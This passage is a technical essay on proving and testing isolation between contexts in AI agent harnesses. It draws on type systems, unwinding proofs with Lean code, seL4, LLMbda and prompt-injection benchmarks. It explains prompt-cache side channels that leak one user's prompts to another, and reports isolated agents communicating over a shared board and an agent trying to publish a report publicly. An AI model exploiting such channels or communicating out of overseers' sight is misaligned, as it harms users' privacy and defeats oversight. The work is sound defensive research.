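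Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler with roughly 400 cases, each combining surrounding code with a snippet that should either run correctly or fail to compile. All of them passed. Because the tests only cover examples, they make a mistake in the checker's implementation less likely but don't prove that it catches every bad program.

With live models, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for a research benchmark. On τ²-bench, it rejected 22.4% of the same model's code for retail tasks and 89% of the code that a smaller Gemini model wrote for telecom tasks. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of the τ²-bench tasks with LACUNA, while an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's result as "on par" with that agent's.

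Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues point out that the type system can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task legitimately needs. Without safe mode, the model's code could also use reflection or start an outside program, neither of which requires a capability.

### Tracking powers and tracking data

Capture checking tracks which capabilities a piece of code holds, whereas labels track where data goes. Odersky and colleagues draw this contrast between TACIT and CaMeL, and it matters a lot for the approval store.

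Suppose the faulty store is a capability that the code for A and the code for B both hold. Capture checking confirms that each function declares its use of the store, and the program compiles even though A's approval still lets B's agent run x without asking. Labels would expose this fault because they track A's influence into and out of the store.

Capture checking is more useful if each context has its own store. B's code can hold `storeB` without `storeA`, and the compiler will reject any use of `storeA`. If two contexts have no capability in common, and capabilities control every effect, neither can influence the other. But most harnesses share something between contexts, such as a cache or a queue, and a builder has to check each shared object some other way.

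The `Classified` wrapper has a similar gap. It marks data as secret but doesn't record whose secret it is, and the paper's design includes a method that combines two wrapped values into one. Ana's and Ben's data could therefore end up in the same wrapper, which the harness might then show to Ben. Separating them would require adding the owner to the wrapper's type.

Both systems also check the agent's code and trust the harness around it. Most of the OpenClaw faults described earlier were in the harness, which neither system checks. Odersky and colleagues explain how an agent could give a subagent some of its capabilities and have the compiler reject code that exceeds them, but they leave a full test with several agents to future work.

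### What types cost

Lamba and colleagues counted the changes that Cocoon required in three programs:

| Program | Original lines | Lines added | Lines deleted | Calls to `declassify` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify client for the terminal | 12,169 | 167 | 54 | 17 |
| Servo, a browser engine | 397,141 | 77 | 44 | 1 |
| Battleship | 383 | 47 | 20 | 2 |

These figures are low partly because the policies were narrow. Cocoon protected only a login secret in the Spotify client and only the body of a web response in Servo. Labelling every prompt, approval and tool result in a harness would affect far more code. Cocoon had no detectable effect on running speed, but Battleship's compile time rose from 2.07 to 2.32 seconds.

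Libraries without labels are a larger problem. Of the Spotify client's 17 calls to `declassify`, 14 were needed to pass the secret to a settings file or to one of two outside libraries that didn't use Cocoon. The compiler can't check what those libraries do with it. A harness passes nearly everything it handles to outside code, including databases, tool servers and the model provider, so it would need many such calls.

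Browsers must stop scripts from one website reading certain responses from another. In Servo, dozens of places in the code read the response body directly. Lamba and colleagues made a small change, turning the body into a `Secret`. All that code then had to go through one function, which contains the program's only `declassify` call and checks whether the response is readable. The compiler doesn't verify that this check is right, but it stops new code from bypassing it. OpenClaw's `session_status` tool needed three fixes because its code repeatedly bypassed the visibility check. That code wouldn't have compiled if session data had been in a wrapper that only the visibility check could open.

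TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each τ²-bench domain needs a few hundred more to describe its tools. Writing the reusable part requires understanding capture checking.

### Python and TypeScript

Most harnesses are written in Python or TypeScript, and neither language has a widely used compiler check for noninterference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA's guarantees don't carry over to the Python software that most agent frameworks use. TypeScript has a type checker, but a programmer can use the type `any` or a cast to bypass it for any value, and the types are removed before the program runs.

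Builders can still use static flow analysis, which searches existing code for paths from a source to a destination without requiring labels in every type. GitHub's CodeQL does this for both languages. A typical query looks for user input that reaches a database command.

Such a query would probably miss the fault in the approval store. A's command goes into the set, but the store returns the constant "allow" or "ask", and CodeQL's standard queries track values but not how they affect which branch runs. The code also has only one `approve` function and one `run` function, and the calling context is identified by a string that exists only at run time, so the tool can't distinguish A's approval from B's.

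The analysis that Xiong and colleagues built to measure test coverage comes closer, because it also accounts for branches. But it tracks what a model reply influences without tracking which context the reply came from. They used it to find code worth testing, where an occasional missed flow does little harm. A sound type system must catch every flow that its theorem covers, so such systems usually forbid features like unchecked casts and reflection.

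Languages with stricter types allow better analysis. *Paralegal* (2025) describes a tool for Rust that checks code against a policy written by privacy engineers, using markers that developers add to the relevant parts of the code. The tool builds a graph of the program's internal dependencies and uses Rust's ownership rules to estimate what library code does. Across eight real applications, it found privacy bugs, including two that were previously unknown. It also supports some policies that plain information-flow control can't express, such as requiring that a program be able to delete certain data.

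A TypeScript team can copy the Servo change without any of these tools. JavaScript's private fields, whose names begin with `#`, are inaccessible outside their class even at run time. A class can keep a session's transcript in such a field and offer one method that checks the caller before returning the transcript. Other code in the harness can then read the field only through that method, although a caller that receives the transcript can still pass it to the wrong context. Python doesn't enforce private fields, so the same class in Python relies on programmers not to access the field directly.

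## Proving noninterference formally

A type checker follows fixed rules, so it rejects the repaired approval store even though the store is safe. A formal proof can use any valid argument about the code, including the fact that (A, x) and (B, x) are different pairs. Unlike a test, it also covers every sequence of operations.

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one. The usual solution, which dates from the 1980s, is to define when two states of the system look the same to B and then prove a few facts, called the unwinding conditions, about single operations.

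### The proof for the approval store

A state of the repaired store is a set of pairs such as (A, x). Two states s and t look the same to B, written s ~ t, if they contain the same approvals for B. Their approvals for A may differ in any way. The three conditions are:

1. **Equal answers.** If s ~ t, then `run(B, x)` returns the same answer in both.
2. **No effect from A.** If one of A's operations turns s into s′, then s ~ s′.
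3. **Likeness preserved.** If s ~ t and the same operation happens in both, the new states s′ and t′ also look the same to B.

The repaired store satisfies all three conditions. Condition 1 holds because `run(B, x)` checks only whether (B, x) is in the set, and s and t agree on that. Condition 2 holds because `approve(A, x)` adds a pair that begins with A, and `run(A, x)` adds nothing. Condition 3 holds for operations by A because, by condition 2, they leave each state equivalent to what it was before, so s′ ~ s ~ t ~ t′. It holds for operations by B because `approve(B, x)` adds the same pair to both states, and `run(B, x)` changes neither.

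The proof extends the conditions from single operations to whole sequences by comparing two copies of the store that start out looking the same to B. The first copy runs a sequence w, and the second runs purge_A(w), which is w without A's operations. Whenever A acts, only the first copy runs the operation, and condition 2 keeps the copies looking the same to B. Whenever B acts, both copies give the same answer by condition 1 and still look the same to B afterwards by condition 3. B therefore receives the same answers from both copies, which is noninterference.

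The copies can differ at the start. One can contain approvals saved for A that the other lacks, so the proof also covers a harness that loads saved approvals from disk.

The faulty store keeps only commands, so `approve(A, x)` turns the empty store into {x}. Condition 2 requires those two states to look the same to B. Condition 1 then requires `run(B, x)` to return the same answer in both, but it returns "ask" for the empty store and "allow" for {x}. No definition of "looks the same" can therefore satisfy both conditions. Under the natural definition for this store, two states look the same to B only if they contain the same commands, since any command can affect B's answers. Condition 2 fails under that definition.

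A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. In the proof assistant Lean, the three conditions for the repaired store take about 20 lines:

```lean
inductive Ctx | A | B

abbrev Store := Ctx → String → Prop     -- which approvals exist

def approve (c : Ctx) (x : String) (s : Store) : Store :=
  fun d y => s d y ∨ (d = c ∧ y = x)

def looksSame (s t : Store) : Prop := ∀ y, s .B y ↔ t .B y

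theorem equal_answers (s t : Store) (h : looksSame s t) (x : String) :
    s .B x ↔ t .B x := h x

theorem no_effect_from_a (s : Store) (x : String) :
    looksSame s (approve .A x s) := by
  intro y; simp [approve]

theorem likeness_preserved (s t : Store) (h : looksSame s t)
    (c : Ctx) (x : String) :
    looksSame (approve c x s) (approve c x t) := by
  intro y; simp [approve, h y]
```

The code omits `run` because `run` doesn't change the store. Removing `d = c ∧` from `approve` gives the faulty store. The proof of `no_effect_from_a` then fails, because it would require showing that B already had an approval for x.

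### Choosing what B can see

A condition can fail even when there is no leak. Suppose each context has its own limit of two approvals, and the store discards that context's oldest approval to make room for a new one. A can no longer displace B's approvals, but condition 3 fails. One state may have B's approvals in the order x, y and another in the order y, x. They look the same under the definition above, but after `approve(B, z)` the first contains y and z and the second contains x and z. The definition has to include the order of B's approvals, and with that change all three conditions hold.

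A proof step can fail on a state that can't occur. For example, if the store keeps a second copy of B's approvals for fast lookup, the prover has to rule out states where the two copies disagree. This requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every operation keeps true. The single-step random tests described earlier also need the invariant, but a proof must show that it holds.

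Spawning needs a weaker third condition. Suppose two states look the same to A, but parent P has approval for x in only one of them. After `spawn(P, A)`, A also has approval for x in only that state, so the states now look different to A, even though the design is working as intended. Rushby's version for policies with an intermediary also requires the states to look the same to the domain that performs the operation. The spawn step reads P's approvals, so the two states in the example look different to it and the condition doesn't apply. When P's approvals match, A receives the same copies in both states.

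The version that looks up P's approvals each time still fails, as it should. A's answers depend on P's current approvals, so A's view has to include them. Any later `approve(P, y)` then changes A's view, although the policy doesn't allow P to affect A directly.

Rushby argued that an earlier unwinding theorem for such policies, by Haigh and Young, was incorrect, and included a computer-checked proof of his own. An error in the theorem would undermine every proof that relied on it. Others have since reused Rushby's framework. For example, *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, describes how von Oheimb adapted it to reason about a security chip made by Infineon.

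### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved that it can divide a computer into partitions whose contents stay separate except where the policy permits a flow. The theorem applies to the 8,830 lines of C that make up the kernel.

The unwinding condition restricts what may affect a partition during one step. The partition's new contents may depend on its own previous contents and the scheduler's. They may also depend on the running partition's contents, but only if the policy lets the running partition send information to this one.

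Under seL4's noninterference theorem, a partition's actions are hidden from the others, but the fact that it ran is not. seL4 gives partitions fixed turns, so code in one partition can work out how many turns the others have had. A harness builder can similarly let context A's existence be visible to context B while hiding everything A does.

Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for an abstract specification of 4,970 lines and relied on an earlier proof that the C code implements that specification. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years. Combining the two proofs works only if the specification leaves no visible choice open, because the code could base that choice on a secret. The team spent about 23 person-months making the specification more deterministic, 26 on the information-flow proofs and 2 on a new scheduler, for a total of 51. The proofs are 27,756 lines long.

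The theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It also requires a setup in which only the timer may interrupt a program, devices may not write directly to memory, and communication channels between partitions are permanent. It doesn't cover timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that the information-flow proofs still excluded timing after the seL4 proofs had been extended to another type of processor.

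One of those restrictions closes a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference might learn whether another partition still had one. Keeping a spare reference that no partition can delete prevents this. A harness could have the same problem if it shuts down a shared tool server when the last session disconnects. B could disconnect, reconnect and check whether the server had restarted, which would reveal whether A was using it.

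The proof required almost no changes to seL4's C code apart from the new scheduler. Much of the proof's practical value is in its list of settings under which the kernel isolates partitions, since seL4 also has features that would break isolation if a system used them across partitions.

### Automated proofs with Nickel

Proving noninterference for a small system doesn't need to take years. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework that checks unwinding conditions automatically. The developer writes the policy, a specification of each operation, an invariant and a definition of which states look the same. The Z3 solver then searches for an operation and a pair of states that break a condition. If it proves that none exist, the specification satisfies noninterference. Otherwise, the developer gets a counterexample.

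| System | Operations | Time for one person to specify and verify | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiStar, an operating system kernel that tracks labels | 46 | 6 weeks | 72 minutes |
| NiKOS, a small kernel that isolates processes | 7 | 2 weeks | 7 seconds |
| ARINC 653, a communication standard for aircraft systems | 14 | 1 week | 8 seconds |

For the two kernels, Nickel also checked that the C code matched the specification, although start-up code and some connecting code remained unverified. For ARINC 653, it checked only the specification. It found three leaks there, which shows that the method can find real flaws, though other researchers had already discovered all three.

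The three leaks came from missing permission checks, identifiers drawn from a shared sequence, and error codes that revealed too much. A harness can easily have all three. For example, if it numbers subagents in order, B can tell from the gaps how many A has started. Numbering each context's subagents separately prevents this. A tool that returns "no such session" for one identifier and "not permitted" for another reveals which sessions exist. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues recommend checking permission first and giving detailed errors only to callers who pass. They also recommend separate resource limits, which could stop A from displacing B's approvals in the store with a shared limit of 100.

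Nickel requires every operation to be deterministic and to finish before the next begins. An approval store can meet those requirements, but a whole harness can't, because it runs tool calls in parallel and samples model replies.

### LLMbda, a proved harness for agents

LLMbda, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, handles replies sampled from a model. They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it.

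LLMbda programs can control conversations directly. `@` sends a prompt and returns the model's reply, `clear` empties the current conversation, and `fork` runs an expression in a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. To read an untrusted email safely, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, ask a model about the email there and return only the answer. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their designs, whereas in LLMbda each program specifies where to use it.

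Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. When a program sends a secret value to the model, the conversation's label becomes secret. The model's reply inherits that label, and any code in the reply runs under it. A forked conversation can therefore become untrusted without affecting the original, but the answer it returns is still untrusted.

The rules also prevent the leak through an untaken branch that affected CaMeL. Suppose a program sends the model an extra message only if a secret is true. If the conversation is public, LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the message. Without this rule, the conversation would become secret if the message were sent and stay public if it weren't, so its label would reveal the secret.

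#### The theorem

Garby and colleagues had to define noninterference for programs that give random results and sometimes never finish. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each visible result. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs don't finish. The theorem requires a single set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

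μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every visible result r.

For example, suppose one starting point leads to "allow" in 60% of runs and the other leads to "ask" in 60%, while the remaining runs never finish. ω would have to give each answer at least 60%, which adds up to 120%, so the program violates the theorem's condition. If both figures were 50%, a suitable ω would exist and the condition would permit the difference. In general, the distance between μ and ν can't exceed the average probability of not finishing, so they must be identical when every run finishes.

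For the proof, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips any computation whose label is too high for the observer and puts an empty value in its place. Its results can't depend on the hidden data, so both starting points give the same probabilities. It also produces each visible result at least as often as a normal run does, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

A run that LLMbda stops for breaking a policy counts as unfinished, so the theorem allows the stop itself to leak information. LLMbda programs can't catch such a stop and try again, but an outside script that restarted the agent after every stop could bring back the repeated leak found in CaMeL's retry loop.

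#### Endorsement

`endorse` lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. In one example, a model assigns a category to an email, and the agent endorses that category after checking that it is on a short fixed list. An attacker can choose among the n categories and so influence the result by at most log₂ n bits, but can't insert text.

A second theorem shows that endorsement never weakens confidentiality, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies. The theorem doesn't protect integrity in this way, so it still holds if a program endorses a false statement that the user approved a deployment.

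#### The interpreter

Most proofs about software concern a model of the program rather than the code that runs. LLMbda's interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the language model, is itself a Lean program, and Garby and colleagues proved that it follows LLMbda's rules. They believe LLMbda is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about its running code.

The proof assumes that the language model's replies depend only on the conversation and chance. It does not cover the code that sends the network request. If a provider let one user's conversations affect replies to another user, the theorem would not apply.

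#### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori first practises its program on invented data, because errors from real, untrusted data would make its next attempt untrusted too. It then runs the finished program on the simulated bank account. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

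| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | – | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | – | 37.5 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points. The results are consistent with Randori being as capable as CaMeL is without its policy checks. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks is clearer under attack, where Randori completed 65% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL completed 30%.

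Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the agent's task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, and without endorsement LLMbda blocked the attack. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan would never include the tool or file the attack needed, so the 423 runs of the other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels.

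### Adding a shared store and concurrent contexts

LLMbda's theorem doesn't yet cover a harness in which A and B run at the same time and share an approval store. The language is sequential, and the theorem assumes that all data sources are inside the program. A program could keep approvals in a record with one labelled field per context, but the built-in update operation gives the new record the combined label of everything in it. After approvals for A and B, the whole store would have the label {A, B}, so B couldn't use it. To avoid this, the program would have to rebuild the record field by field.

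A more practical approach is to verify the store separately. If the store completes each operation before starting the next, any mixture of requests from A and B is a sequence of operations, and the unwinding proof covers every sequence. The builder then has to show that operations happen one at a time. If `approve` reads and writes in separate steps, A can overwrite an approval that B received between them. A model that includes those steps fails condition 2 because A's write changes B's view.

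The rest of the harness needs a separate argument that B's prompts contain only B's own data, the store's answers to B and whatever the policy permits. The builder must also prove that every store operation finishes, because LLMbda's theorem would not rule out A's agent stopping while it holds the store's lock, which would leave B's agent waiting forever.

### Proofs for memory and tool calls

Two systems from October 2026 have proofs of narrower properties that a harness could use now. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory from hostile text. The main model can't read untrusted memories and receives only a reference to each one. A second model, which has no tools, can search and summarise them. To use an untrusted value, the agent has to pass it through a gate, where a person or another model sees the exact value, its source and the user's original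 instruction before deciding whether to approve it.

Under the first theorem, Action Integrity, every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a byte-for-byte match for a value the user approved for that tool. The approval isn't tied to the task, the time or the other arguments, so if a user confirms an account number for a $20 payment, the agent can reuse it later for a payment of a different amount. A builder who wants narrower approvals would have to add those fields to the approval key, as OpenClaw's developers did.

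The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same user inputs but different untrusted memories. If everything shown at the gate, including the decisions, is the same in both runs, the main model's actions are also the same. This is noninterference with a deliberate exception for what the gate displays.

Both theorems assume that the harness labels sources correctly, never changes stored text and displays it accurately. Action Integrity also assumes that the approvals are trustworthy. Lean has checked the theorems for a single user. They cover isolation between the user and outside content, not between users. Once enough people approve a memory, the system's shared tier deliberately makes it available to everyone without further confirmation.

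*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a new proof for every tool call. In its example, an agent arranges a trip under a contract that limits spending to €2,000, requires hotel ratings of at least 7 and allows only the consulate to receive the traveller's passport. Before each call, a program called the Airlock computes the statement the agent must prove. If the agent tries to book a hotel rated 5, the statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the call doesn't run.

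The guarantee holds for any agent, including one an attacker controls, as long as the agent can act on what the contract protects only through the Airlock. The agent runs inside the Airlock's sandbox, and the contract's tools are its only connection to the outside. Some data stays hidden even from the agent, which can send the passport but never receives its contents. The parties must also trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The work covers one agent under one contract.

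For the approval store, a contract could allow B's agent to run x only with a proof that the store contains (B, x). This would prevent B from using A's approval, but A could still displace B's approvals if the store has a shared limit. The contract restricts each execution separately, so it doesn't generally establish noninterference.

### What happens when AI writes the proofs

The human effort that went into seL4's proofs may no longer be a good guide to how much a new proof would take. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the historic burden of formal methods, which was writing specifications and proofs by hand. Their own design relies on this, because an agent has to find a proof for every tool call, using automated proof tools, its own model or a separate AI prover. The Airlock only has to check the proof, which is easy even when finding it is hard. Unwinding proofs suit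 the same division of labour because they consist of many separate cases that a proof assistant can check.

AI can also safely make some of the choices in an unwinding proof. Nobody has to trust the invariant or the definition of which states look the same, because any choice that satisfies the conditions is good enough. An AI system can try thousands of candidates and let the proof assistant reject the bad ones. A reviewer should still check which axioms the finished proof uses, in case it assumes what it was supposed to prove. Garby and colleagues list the axioms behind their theorems, and all are standard in Lean.

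The theorem itself needs human review. Every harness needs its own statement of what each context observes and which flows the policy permits. If the model leaves out something that B can see, such as the settings page of saved approvals, the proof for the repaired store still succeeds. LLMbda's second theorem has a similar weakness, because its users choose how to divide labels into integrity and confidentiality parts. If they put everything in the integrity part, the theorem remains true but protects nothing.

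Nickel has a computer do the proving, but its developers still spent two months trying different definitions of noninterference. When they verified individual systems, the slowest part was deciding what each domain could observe. AI may speed up that work by proposing definitions and finding counterexamples, but it can't tell from the code alone whether users want a subagent's approval to apply to its parent.

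The model also has to match the code. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues found a mismatch in an earlier verified kernel, mCertiKOS. Its specification treated loading a program file as having no effect, while the code allocated memory and used part of the process's quota. Similarly, if a developer added a harness command that imports approvals from another session, but nobody added it to the model, the old proof would still pass.

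seL4 avoids most of this risk because its proof refers to the actual C code, so developers can recheck it automatically after every change. LLMbda avoids it by running the code that the theorem describes. A team with a TypeScript harness could move the approval store into a small verified component and send every approval through it. If that is too much work, the team can generate random sequences of operations, run them in both the model and the real store, and check that the answers match. This is still only a test, but it can catch a change to an existing operation that the model doesn't include. To catch new operations as well, the build can fail whenever the store has a public function that the model lacks.

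## Checking the assumptions behind a test or proof

The proof for the repaired approval store covers only the saved approvals and the answers to `run`. If A's work slows B's agent down, or a plug-in edits the saved approvals directly, A affects B even though the proof is correct. Even seL4's proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work properly. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking five questions:

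1. Does the claim include everything B can notice?
2. Does the code that users run match what someone checked?
3. Can the person who answers approval requests carry influence from A to B?
4. Can the contexts meet outside the harness?
5. Does the policy itself permit the harm?

A builder who finds a gap can extend the model to cover it and check again, move the contexts into separate processes or machines, remove the shared resource, or state in the claim that the gap is not covered.

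### What B can notice

Model providers save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. This prompt caching makes the reply start sooner, so B can send a prompt with a guessed beginning and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently used the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching. They sent some prompts that should hit the cache and others that should miss it, then tested whether the two sets of response times came from different distributions. They found caching at 8 providers, and at 7 of those all users shared the cache. Each test cost between $1.69 and $8.44. Providers have since limited sharing to a single account or organisation. The audit is a two-run comparison of probabilities and needs no access to the provider's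 code.

An account boundary doesn't separate Ana from Ben if the harness sends both users' prompts with one API key. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found this problem at OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept two accounts' caches apart when the accounts called them directly. When the accounts went through OpenRouter, which used its own credentials for all its customers, one account's prompts produced cache hits for the other at all three providers. The hit rate was only 4.8% at OpenAI. At Groq, a timing test alone would have missed the sharing because the difference in response times wasn't statistically significant, but Groq's count of tokens served from its cache revealed it.

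Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, use that count in a four-request test that a harness builder could copy:

| Request | Tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|
| Alice sends a new prompt | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 |
| Alice repeats it | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 |

Bob's 1,408 tokens are the leak. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and the unrelated prompt shows that the count isn't high for every prompt. All five open-source gateways in the study gave this result with OpenAI when two customers shared a credential, and none gave each customer a separate credential by default. On OpenRouter, the researchers found reads across accounts for 12 of 28 heavily used models, and results for another 11 were inconclusive. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive words from a second test account's prompt, choosing among four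 candidates for each word.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces such leaks to cache keys that depend only on the text, not on who sent it. The faulty approval store has the same flaw and the same fix, which is to include the sender's identity in the key. But the provider has to receive that identity. One gateway that Sun and colleagues tested passed on the customer's identity for one type of request and dropped it for another.

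Few builders will want to turn caching off. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code engineer who says the team builds its entire harness around prompt caching and treats a low hit rate as an incident. Some model-serving software lets a client limit cache reuse to chosen requests. If that option isn't available, a harness can insert a random identifier for each context after the public instructions and before any private text. A cache match ends at the first difference, so contexts with different identifiers can't share cached private text. Sun and colleagues estimate that splitting the cache at that point raises costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. B could still learn that someone had recently used the public instructions.

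Caching is only one of the channels that a list of answers and prompts might leave out:

| What B notices | How A can affect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rate-limit error | A has used up a shared quota | Reserve a quota for each context |
| A slow reply or tool call | A's work occupies a shared machine | Use separate machines, or exclude timing from the claim |
| The wording of an error | It depends on whether A's session exists | Return the same error in both cases |
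| The bill | A's earlier prompt made B's cheaper | Separate the caches, or charge B the full price |
| Details of the model's reply | The provider processed both requests in one batch | Change the server's settings, or state the exclusion |

Capping one workload's use of a shared quota doesn't protect that workload from the others. For example, Anthropic lets administrators cap the share of an organisation's rate limits that Claude Code may use. This keeps Claude Code from exhausting the limits for everyone else, but guaranteeing Claude Code a share requires capping the other workloads too.

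The batch channel comes from dynamic quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely and adapts the rounding to the data in the batch. *Quantamination* (Foerster et al., 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this to steal another user's data from the same batch. At least four popular machine-learning frameworks have settings that allow the leak, in some cases by default. A builder who relies on an outside provider usually can't inspect those settings, so the isolation claim has to exclude this channel.

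An exclusion is stronger when a measurement supports it. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tested whether one request could detect that another, unrelated request carried a long prompt. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty, the upper bounds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were between 0.019 and 0.037, which is within measurement noise. In laboratory systems, however, such requests can reveal each other's cache hits. A builder could cite the result for the services and kinds of request tested, but not for their own small server.

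A guarantee can state precisely what it excludes and still leave a large gap. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) specifies which pairs of cache states an attacker can still tell apart under its defence. Sun and Xiao object that the defence leaves the first reuse of a prompt by another user visible, and that an attacker needs only one probe.

### Whether the checked code is the code that runs

Sun and Xiao also show how to test a proof's assumptions on real code. Their system, Isonomy, lets all requests share a cache but delays replies that would reveal a cache hit. The analysis of one version assumes that the scheduler takes the same steps for a request whether or not it hits the cache. To test this, they ran the deployed scheduler with and without a hit in 9,673 scenarios, and the request's first token came at a different step in 28 of them. Most of these differences occurred when two requests were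 due at exactly the same moment, which never happened in the real runs they examined.

A program can also be proved correct and still run on software that has bugs. lean-zip is a compression library that AI wrote and proved correct in Lean. According to Lean's creator, de Moura, its theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under one gibibyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) reports that fuzzing the library found two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside what the proofs covered. One, which no specification had ruled out, let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime. Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1, but any harness component written in Lean, including LLMbda's interpreter, still depends on the runtime being correct.

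The proof checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. Lean's list of axioms looked normal, so a reviewer who checked only the axioms would have missed the problem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A reviewer should recheck old proofs with a repaired version, especially if an untrusted program wrote them.

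Arithmetic is another common mismatch between a proof's assumptions and the running system. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data, but Lean's developers (2026) describe an attack that broke this protection by exploiting how computers round numbers. They also describe SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses, and name the part of its toolchain that users still have to trust. A harness builder can likewise publish a list of what its users have to trust.

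In an approval store, the database is the most likely place for the proof's assumptions to fail. The proof assumes that two different context names never match, but MySQL's default text comparison ignores case, so a lookup for session `aB7` can return the approvals for session `Ab7`. Comparing identifiers byte by byte fixes this. PostgreSQL's default isolation level doesn't prevent the race in which A's write erases B's approval, but storing each approval as a separate row does. The tests should run on the same database and settings as the live service.

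Plug-ins and libraries can bypass the model. In the Python example, a plug-in in the same process can add (B, x) to `store.approved` without calling `approve`. Running plug-ins in a separate process removes that access. Libraries need their own updates, and operating-system notices won't cover them all. Debian's *CVE-2026-25536* marks the cross-client leak in the MCP library "not for us", which means Debian doesn't ship the software. A build can instead check its installed packages against a database such as OSV, which lists the affected versions.

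Finally, a setting may turn the check off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rules allowing shell commands, and many of those rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. In such sessions, separate approvals for A and B provide little protection. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user changes mode. The model of the harness therefore has to include the permission mode. A test at start-up can also request a harmless command that nobody has approved and confirm that the harness stops it.

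### The person who approves

Suppose A's agent sends 60 routine approval requests in an afternoon, and B's agent then asks to run a dangerous command. The same person answers all the requests and allows the command out of habit. A has changed what B's agent may do, even though every approval is in the right record. A two-run comparison won't detect this because it treats the person's answers as inputs and keeps the answers to B's requests the same in both runs.

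Anthropic's figures suggest that the habit is strong. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study didn't examine several contexts at once, but a person's attention probably doesn't recover completely whenever the next request comes from a different agent.

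A request can also mislead a careful person. If the dialog shows a description written by B's agent, such as "run the tests", the person may approve a command that does something else. The harness should display the exact command, which context wants to run it, and where the approval will apply. A test can check that the displayed command is the one that runs, but no proof about the harness can establish that the person understood it.

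Fewer prompts should help. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. But it allowed the other 11%, so it can't support a claim that unsafe commands never run. A sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary by limiting what a command can reach, although Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Assigning different people to A and B removes the shared approver. If the same person has to answer prompts for both, the isolation claim should exclude that person's decisions.

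### Meeting outside the harness

A's agent can push a file to a repository that B's agent later reads, and neither action touches the harness's shared state. Agents can also pass information through an issue tracker, a calendar or a public website. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated over a shared message board.

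Agents may also use outside services without planning to communicate. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt.

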